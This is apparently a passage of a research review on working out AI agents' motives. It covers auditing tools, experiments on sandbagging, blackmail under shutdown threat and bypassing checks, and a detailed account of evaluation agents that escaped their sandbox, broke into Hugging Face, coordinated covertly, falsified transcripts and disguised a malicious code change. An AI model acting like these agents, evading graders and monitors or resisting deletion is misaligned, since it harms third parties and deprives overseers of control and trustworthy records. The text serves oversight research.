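The three best tools require more control over the model's input than a chat window gives, but no access to its internals. They worked well only when a second model wrote many varied prompts for them. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, it did no better than with chat alone.

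One of these tools lets the investigator make the model write users' messages. It exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, which the chat-only investigator rarely noticed. When made to write users' messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the model's training.

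Access to internals helped less in AuditBench than in Anthropic's game. Averaged over five tools, it raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models trained harder not to confess, the same tools lowered the success rate by almost 4 percentage points. AuditBench's investigator couldn't search the training data, which may explain part of the difference.

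Some investigators had the right evidence and still named the wrong behaviour. One model's replies became steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy. Steering a model towards honesty often made it falsely report that it was misaligned, which misled investigators.

Success also depends on how much the model reveals about its goal. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent tried to uncover planted biases about race, gender or age. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often an auditor without access to the model's internals found it (correlation 0.79). In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues report that a person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic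 and flagged neither of two harmless ones, but nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Sheshadri and colleagues report that queries alone were not enough to find models that deliberately underperformed. That game had ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate a detection rate.

### Identifying the model behind an agent

An outside overseer may not know which model an agent runs on. Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, identify the model from the errors the agent makes when it calls tools. They ask the agent to copy an awkward string of characters exactly into a tool's input. Models divide text into pieces differently, so one model may miscopy a string that another copies correctly, and the tool then returns an error. The agent tries to repair the call, and models also differ in the order in which they try repairs.

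AgentTrace uses practice runs to estimate how often each candidate model follows one repair with another, then picks the candidate that makes the observed sequences most probable. The six candidates were GPT-4o and five other models told to pretend to be GPT-4o. AgentTrace picked the right one 65% of the time after one test string, 93% after ten and 96% after fifty. The small and large versions of Llama 3 divide text identically, so the first error alone couldn't separate them. Adding the repairs raised accuracy on that pair from 50% to 93%.

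The method uses only actions that an outside overseer could see, but the overseer must be able to send the test strings and have the right model on the list. It also does not reveal the agent's aim. In Storf and colleagues' experiment, the same three models produced both the honest and the covert runs, so knowing which model produced a run would not have helped to tell whether it was honest or covert. An agent's aim often comes from its instructions, but Zhao and colleagues designed AgentTrace to give the same answer whatever those instructions are.

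*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separates the problem of identifying a chatbot's model from that of detecting whether two chatbots run the same hidden instructions. A match between instructions could link two scams without revealing what the instructions are. A match in either model or instructions could still help an overseer decide which runs to group together when combining weak evidence from many runs.

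### Changing the environment to test a motive

*Model Incrimination* (2026) investigates why a model did something alarming. The researchers built six environments in which models misbehave. They first read the model's reasoning text for possible motives, then change the environment in ways that should affect the behaviour under one motive but not another. Since nobody knows the true motive, they look for agreement between independent experiments.

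In one case, this overturned an apparent explanation based on self-preservation. In *Why did my model do that?*, an earlier account of this work, Aditya and Gerson gave DeepSeek's R1 an easy maths test and a document saying that a model scoring above 50% would have its abilities removed instead of being deployed. R1 deliberately underperformed in 60.5% of runs. When the threat applied to scores below 50% instead, R1 deliberately underperformed in only about 1% of runs, so it could do the maths.

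R1's reasoning suggested another explanation. The reasoning often considered the possibility that the user wanted a low score, and sometimes concluded that the document was an instruction to fail. Aditya and Gerson therefore rewrote the materials so that the consequence still applied but no longer looked like a request. In one version, the document made clear that the user hadn't meant the model to see the warning. An agent trying to save itself would still have had a reason to fail, but with the changes combined, R1 underperformed in only 4.2% of runs.

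Suppose confusion predicts that R1 will underperform in 5% of the changed runs, while self-preservation predicts that it will still underperform in 60%. Each changed run in which R1 does its best is then 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, times as probable under confusion. Ten such runs in a row multiply the odds in favor of confusion by about 5,700. More runs in the original environment would not have changed the odds, because both explanations predict 60% there.

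That calculation assumes that the changes removed only the apparent instruction, but they also moved the warning and made the document longer, which may have reduced the warning's effect on R1. With OpenAI's o3, underperformance fell from 31.6% to zero, but the researchers couldn't read its full reasoning. When a reader challenged the conclusion in the comments on *Why did my model do that?*, one researcher stood by the claim about R1 but called the evidence on o3 "far from conclusive".

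The other cases in the same account show how much one change can reveal:

| What the model did | What the researchers changed | How often before | How often after |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 hid that an earlier copy of itself had rigged a test to keep models out of weapons | A whistleblowing developer had rigged the test instead | 46.9% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 warned investors that a company's main client used its product to surveil an ethnic minority | Removed the ethically troubling content | 65% | 35% |
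| Kimi K2 Thinking read a secret number from a file instead of working it out from unreliable clues | Made the clues reliable | 76.8% | 8.1% |

An observer who saw only the first case might have concluded that R1 opposed autonomous weapons. Other models' deception rates fell by at most half when the rigging came from a developer, so R1's behaviour depended unusually heavily on whether an earlier copy had done the rigging. In its reasoning, R1 often argued that it should act consistently with the earlier copy because they were the same model. But R1 hid the rigging much less often when the researchers removed one sentence from the earlier copy's note, in which the copy said it hoped the reader would understand.

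Kimi K2.5 had no single motive for its warnings in the investor case. The warning rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several concerns together. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made almost no difference on its own, but it cut the rate from 19% to 3% once the other main concerns were gone. Someone who tested one change at a time would have wrongly concluded that the country didn't matter. The model's own explanations were also a poor guide to its motives. They mentioned protecting investors in every case and ethics in 84%, although removing the ethical content had by far the largest effect of any single change.

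### A motive that the tests confirmed

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case from *Model Incrimination* in which the unflattering explanation held up. Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a software library and save its work. The library already contained many errors, and the new check blocked the save until someone fixed them. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions. Its reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

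The model took the shortcut less often as the researchers reduced the number of errors, and the rate fell smoothly, as expected if it was avoiding effort. When asked what someone else should do, the model never recommended leaving the errors, although we would expect it to do so sometimes if it had misunderstood the task.

The researchers then tested whether the model knew that the user would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would check, and one option was too narrow to reveal the shortcut. The model chose that option no more often after taking the shortcut than after doing the job properly. This is weak evidence that it didn't know the user would disapprove, because it may have suspected a test, not understood the choice, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to hide it.

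The same post lists ten alarming behaviours from published work that turned out to have more benign explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. It did so in 86% of runs, but in only 18% after researchers removed a prompt telling it to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The list is a good reason to investigate before naming a motive, but it can't show what share of alarming behaviour is benign, because the examples were chosen to show why investigation is needed.

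### What survives without the reasoning text

| Step in the investigation | Can run the model but not read its reasoning | Has only the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Propose possible motives | Yes, but it is easier to miss the right one | Yes, with the same weakness |
| Change the environment and count what the model does | Yes | No |
| Check how the model understood the change | Only indirectly | No |
| Remove sentences from the reasoning and rerun | No | No |
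| Ask the model why it acted | Yes, but the answers are unreliable | No |

The main experiments would still work without access to a model's reasoning, because they only count how often it takes an action, such as failing a test, warning an investor or reading a forbidden file, under different conditions. The hard part would be knowing which conditions to try. The idea that R1 was confused came from its reasoning text. An investigator who had thought only of self-preservation might have varied the severity of the threat and never clarified what the user wanted.

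*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that it wouldn't be enough for a model's reasoning text to let an investigator answer any yes-or-no question correctly, because the investigator also needs the text to discover which questions to ask. The paper credits this argument mostly to Rohin Shah.

The results are also harder to interpret without the reasoning. Aditya and Gerson used it to rule out the possibility that R1 trusted the developer's note less in one version than in the other, since R1 expressed doubt at similar rates in both (12% and 17%). They also used it to exclude runs in which Kimi K2.5 wrote that it might be in a test.

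An overseer who has only logs can't run any of these experiments, but can ask the operator to keep what someone else would need to run them. According to the post, that means at least the full message history and a copy of the files as they were at the time. Even that may not be enough if the agent used live websites, which will have changed since.

### Opening the model to separate beliefs from goals

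A false belief can make an agent appear to have a different goal. If GPT-OSS believes the marked square is two squares to the left of its real position, it will walk efficiently to the wrong square. An observer who scores candidate goals by counting extra steps would then conclude that the wrong square was its goal.

To look for such mistakes, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to predict the contents of each grid square from the model's activations. The resulting rough map identified up to about 76% of squares correctly and, on average, placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their real positions. They then checked each move against both the real grid and the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% on average were right on the map. They conclude that inaccurate beliefs, not a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the agent's failures.

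That figure probably overstates how much the map explains. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to any given square, so a wrong map will make some bad moves look sensible by luck. The share was 88% on nearly open grids but 37% in mazes, where only one move is ever right. Luck would produce a similar pattern. Over all moves, the real grid matched 87% of the agent's choices, and the decoded map matched 83%.

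The map's accuracy also depended on when it was read. It fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned about its move, while another probe became better at predicting the next move. The researchers did not establish that the model used the map. Its moves changed only when they altered its activations in every layer at once, in particular parts of the input.

Another limitation, which matters more for covert goals, is that the probe was trained on examples labeled with the goal square, so it finds where the model places the goal it was given. If the agent had secretly been pursuing the key, this probe would not have revealed it. Project Telos suggests that an agent that looks incompetent might be tracking its distance to some other target, but to detect that, someone would first have to think of the target and train a probe for it.

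Claude Mythos 5's upload of a malicious package to PyPI poses the same problem outside a grid. If the model believed it was in a simulation, the upload was a mistake. But according to Anthropic, the environment contained clear evidence that the internet was real, and the model may have disregarded or misinterpreted it. The upload would look the same in either case. Replaying the run with more obvious evidence could help distinguish the two cases, because an agent that had only misinterpreted the evidence should be more likely to stop.

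## The Hugging Face intrusion: the same agents judged from outside and from inside

After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated the main model responsible, so nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the break-in with it. Two groups have judged the same agents from different records, and they disagreed about the agents' main goal. Hugging Face worked from logs of what the agents did. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also read what the agents wrote to themselves and to one another.

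The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must exploit a given software flaw to capture a secret string, or flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but let them install software through an internal service called Artifactory. From 8 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents used Artifactory to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. They took over a sandbox (an isolated computer for running code) that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, and worked from there. On 11 July they got into Hugging Face's servers through the system that processes uploaded datasets, and by the next day they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. OpenAI connected its agents with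 the break-in only on 20 July, after an alert about its own network.

### What Hugging Face knew before OpenAI came forward

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, gave no motive. The company described an autonomous AI system that had carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes and collected credentials. It thought the system was built on software for security research, which was a good guess, but it didn't know which model the system used. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, still described the attacker only as an AI agent framework.

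The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own and that they had broken in to obtain solutions to ExploitGym. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, where Hugging Face judges the whole intrusion to be an attempt to steal the test solutions instead of solving the challenge.

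That judgement is poor evidence of how much logs alone can reveal about a motive. OpenAI had already written that its models "inferred that Hugging Face potentially hosted models, datasets and solutions", and Hugging Face's summary uses almost the same words. The summary also refers readers to OpenAI's account, and OpenAI says it contributed to the timeline.

An analyst could have reached much of the conclusion from the logs without OpenAI's help. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or with CyberGym, a similar test. Someone looking for customer data to sell would probably have opened more. An analyst could have concluded that the attacker wanted benchmark material, but a person trying to top a leaderboard or a company collecting training data might have taken the same files. OpenAI ruled out those explanations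 by revealing that the agents were taking the test themselves. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also treats the first disclosure as the victim's view and OpenAI's account as the part Hugging Face couldn't provide.

Hugging Face may have been close to finding this out. According to OpenAI's technical report, when the two companies compared findings on 20 July, Hugging Face said it had come across the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation. It had also already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found in the agents' files. The address was a good lead to the source of the attack, though the server could also have belonged to another victim whose machines the attacker was using.

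### What the logs contained

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. It reconstructed the actions from logs on the Modal sandbox, some of which it obtained while stopping the attack, and matched them with records from its own servers. The agents had administrator rights on the sandbox, so they could have altered its logs. Hugging Face's own records were a more independent check, at least until the agents gained administrator access to its servers too.

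The agents had encrypted much of what they sent. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a simple search of the logs revealed only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face found after working out the key. An overseer can therefore have the logs for days without being able to read most of the important content.

The inside inquiry had far more to go on. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, drew on about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning text, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to a shared message board. Their account explains the daily totals in Hugging Face's log:

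| Date | Actions Hugging Face recovered | What the transcripts and messages add |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Agents take over the Modal sandbox and start group projects to fool the test's grader |
| 10 July | 1,135 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials and posts them for the others |
| 11 July | 7,677 | An agent finds a way in, another reproduces it, and hundreds join |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Many agents stop running at about 1:30 am UTC |
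| 13 July | 1,130 | Hugging Face shuts out those that remain |

The surge on 11 July came from agents abandoning other projects to join the intrusion. The fall on 12 July came largely from runs ending, including those of all eleven agents that the investigators' software ranked as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think that some external process killed them. From outside, the totals look like one attacker's plan, with a slow search for a way in, a rush once it found one, and a last day of copying data and cleaning up. noze calls this pattern familiar to anyone who has dealt with intrusions. An observer who took the fall as a sign that the attacker had what it came for would have been wrong, because the agents didn't choose it.

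### One intruder or seven hundred

Hugging Face knew the attack came from many sandboxes, but its summary describes a single agent. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and roughly 700 joined the attack. If those 700 had contributed equally to the 17,600 actions, Hugging Face would have had about 25 actions from each. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long.

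The board was on OpenAI's Artifactory server, where Hugging Face couldn't see it. Agents used it to hand out assignments, veto one another's plans and recruit volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' chances of passing. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

People with access to the board could still fail to understand it. On 27 June an alert led OpenAI's responders to agents that were using Artifactory as an improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that the evaluation could continue. In early July OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory after an outage, which happened to wipe the board. According to the technical report, the leaders handling the outage hadn't grasped what the messages meant.

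Many agents can carry out a single attack for several reasons, but goal recognition usually assumes one agent with one goal. The question an overseer should ask therefore depends on the number of agents. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers had no definite plan for them. It reasoned that other agents' hidden logs might contain something new, that it had a large budget left, and that it could help the others.

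### What the agents were after

The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents with such tasks looked for a way to cheat. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But some had read the paper and came to believe that a grader would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag without the intended exploit, so they wanted a way past the grader.

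Wijk and colleagues had a language model list the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning for joining the attack, all of them during the busiest hour for joining:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts at the tests | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
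| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack in the test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have given both of the top two reasons. When limited to one main motive per agent, the language model chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely. They also say the two motives are often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want the record of another attempt for a purpose other than copying its solution.

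Hugging Face correctly concluded that the agents were trying to pass the evaluation without solving it, but mistakenly treated the answers as their main target. It had little chance of seeing the mistake from the logs, because an agent looking for solutions and an agent looking for clues about the grader would open the same datasets.

People with full access also emphasize different causes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day as the independent investigation, calls looking up solutions a primary driver of the incident. But it also says that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, because of what they believed about the grader. OpenAI's technical report attributes the attack to an attempt to steal solutions.

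The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed by handing it in. This could mislead an observer who scores each candidate goal by how much more work the agents did than the goal required. Breaking into another company is far more work than the agents needed to do to pass the test, so an observer who knew how the real grader worked would give their true goal, passing the test, a very low score. The observer can score it correctly only by using the agents' own beliefs about the grader, which appeared in their reasoning and messages.

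Some good evidence about motive didn't depend on private reasoning at all. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. By that measure, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47$$

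This pattern fits agents that turn to cheating when they can't pass. If the agents just liked breaking into things, they would have discussed the solvable tasks more often. Anyone with the list of tasks, the past results and the messages could repeat the calculation.

### Restraint and concealment

Some of the agents' actions stopped short of doing damage. One agent established that a weakness would let it run a command on Hugging Face's servers but didn't run one, which was in effect a dry run. By itself, this could be a sign of caution, an ethical limit or preparation for an attack. Soon afterwards, an agent ran a command through the same weakness, so the dry run helped to prepare the attack, whatever the agent that did the dry run intended.

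An action that looks like a harmless trial can be the attack. On 13 July an agent opened a draft change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, with a note calling it temporary diagnostics that nobody should merge. Nobody merged it, but opening the draft was enough to trigger Hugging Face's automated tests, which ran the agent's code. Wijk and colleagues think the agent chose the wording to avoid attention.

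The agents' reasoning text explains some of their restraint. One agent held a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's servers. It decided to do neither because of the ethical risk, but kept investigating with stolen credentials. Another concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. More often the agents noticed the problem and continued. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one wrote. In the 10 to 30 transcripts the investigators checked for this, agents often recognised that what they were doing was unintended. The fact that an agent avoided damage therefore doesn't show that it thought it had permission to be there.

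No agent tried to warn a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some of those agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, or that they had nobody to report to.

Hugging Face had evidence in the encrypted traffic and misleading labels that the agents were hiding something, but it couldn't tell from whom. In their reasoning, the agents often wrote about getting past automated security checks and fooling the automated grader, but rarely about deceiving people. Hugging Face's first disclosure also said that it had separated real damage from "decoy activity". Some of those decoys may have been deliberate, but with hundreds of agents repeating each other's work, much of the activity would have achieved nothing without being meant to distract anyone.

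### Falsified records

The agents' interest in the grader gave them a reason to alter their own transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, the 7% mentioned earlier, the record of a tool call no longer matched what had happened on the machine. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. They expect the true share to be somewhat higher, because their automated search missed several cases, including one by the agent that started the message board.

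OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. This is compatible with the investigators' finding if OpenAI didn't observe these cases, or if its graders and monitors read a different record from the transcripts it handed over, and an auditor would want to know which explanation applies.

Agents also tried to delete evidence. The investigators found no case where they succeeded up to 13 July, when the period under examination ended. Over the next six days, agents gained much wider control of OpenAI's research systems, and the investigators can't rule out that agents deleted evidence then.

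Hugging Face's narrower record is useful for checking the transcripts. A transcript may misstate a command, but a request that reached Hugging Face's servers also left a trace there. Comparing the two records could therefore expose a false entry about the attack, though not one about a command that never left OpenAI's network.

### How far to trust the view from inside

OpenAI set the boundaries of the independent investigation, choosing the dates and adding one of the seven questions. The investigators couldn't examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI also redacted some details and limited the published report to 30 passages of raw reasoning. The private version had more than 100, so readers have to rely on paraphrases for others. Wijk and colleagues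 state that, except where they say otherwise, no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions. They also admit that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

OpenAI selected the transcripts as well, but the investigators tested the selection by drawing messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three to an author among the first 285 or so transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search, some of which the investigators already had. With the larger set, they found at least a likely author for 99 of 100 messages. Any overseer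 with two overlapping records can run this check without access to the model.

The investigators had only six days, far too little time to read the transcripts themselves, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It missed a large amount of data in one analysis and invented differences between two datasets in another. It also tended to adopt the outlook of the agent it was reading about. Its write-up of the misleading draft change didn't make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

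Hugging Face's inquiry also relied on an AI reader. Commercial models refused to process the attack commands, so the company ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines. The disagreement about motive is therefore partly between two sets of AI-assisted readings, and people checked only a small part of each.

Even a perfect reader of the transcripts would have had only the agents' stated reasons. Those reasons are worth taking seriously here because the agents wrote openly about cheating and altering their transcripts, and a search of all the transcripts found no sign that they had shaped their reasoning to fool the grader. But the experiments on Kimi K2.5 showed that stated reasons can be sincere and still be a poor guide to what drives a model. They can also rest on a false belief, as when Mythos 5 described real systems as simulated.

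An experiment could separate the two motives better than reading more logs. Researchers could put the solutions in one dataset and the grader's code in another, then see which the agents opened first. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this because, according to OpenAI, the main model, which made up about 95% of the agents involved, was off limits even to the company's own researchers.

OpenAI has since run a different experiment, which measured how often a model compromises outside systems during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model has the software and instructions that OpenAI's customers use. Behaviour that changes so much with the setting is hard to attribute to a fixed urge to attack. The result doesn't help to decide whether the agents were trying to steal the solutions or the grader, because better instructions should discourage them from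 stealing either.

### A second case, at AISI

AISI's cyber-security tests raised similar questions in the same month. AISI learned of its agents' attacks on real targets from Tor traffic, but couldn't determine the agents' goals from that traffic.

The agent that pressed a human reviewer to accept its code, then edited its earlier activity when challenged, left more informative evidence. As with the radio call to the Eagle S, the response to a challenge was better evidence than anything before it. An agent that thought its conduct was acceptable would have had little reason to rewrite its history, so the edits are strong evidence that it meant to mislead whoever read the page. An outsider could have found them without any reasoning text. Why the agent wanted the code accepted is less clear, because the edits are weak evidence of that. It may have been trying to complete the exercise, and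 it may even have taken the reviewer for part of it.

The agent's purpose is easier to infer in AISI's misconfigured test, where the task had no solution and the model tried to reach the evaluation infrastructure. An agent that does this when it can't solve the task probably wants to pass. Much of the evidence for that is the fact that the task had no solution, which an overseer can establish without reading the agent's reasoning. But as in the Hugging Face case, we can't infer the agent's more specific aim. It might have been looking for an answer, trying to reach the grader, or just trying to find out why nothing worked.

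An overseer also shouldn't assume that each of these agents acted alone. Wijk and colleagues note, linking to AISI's incident report, that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.
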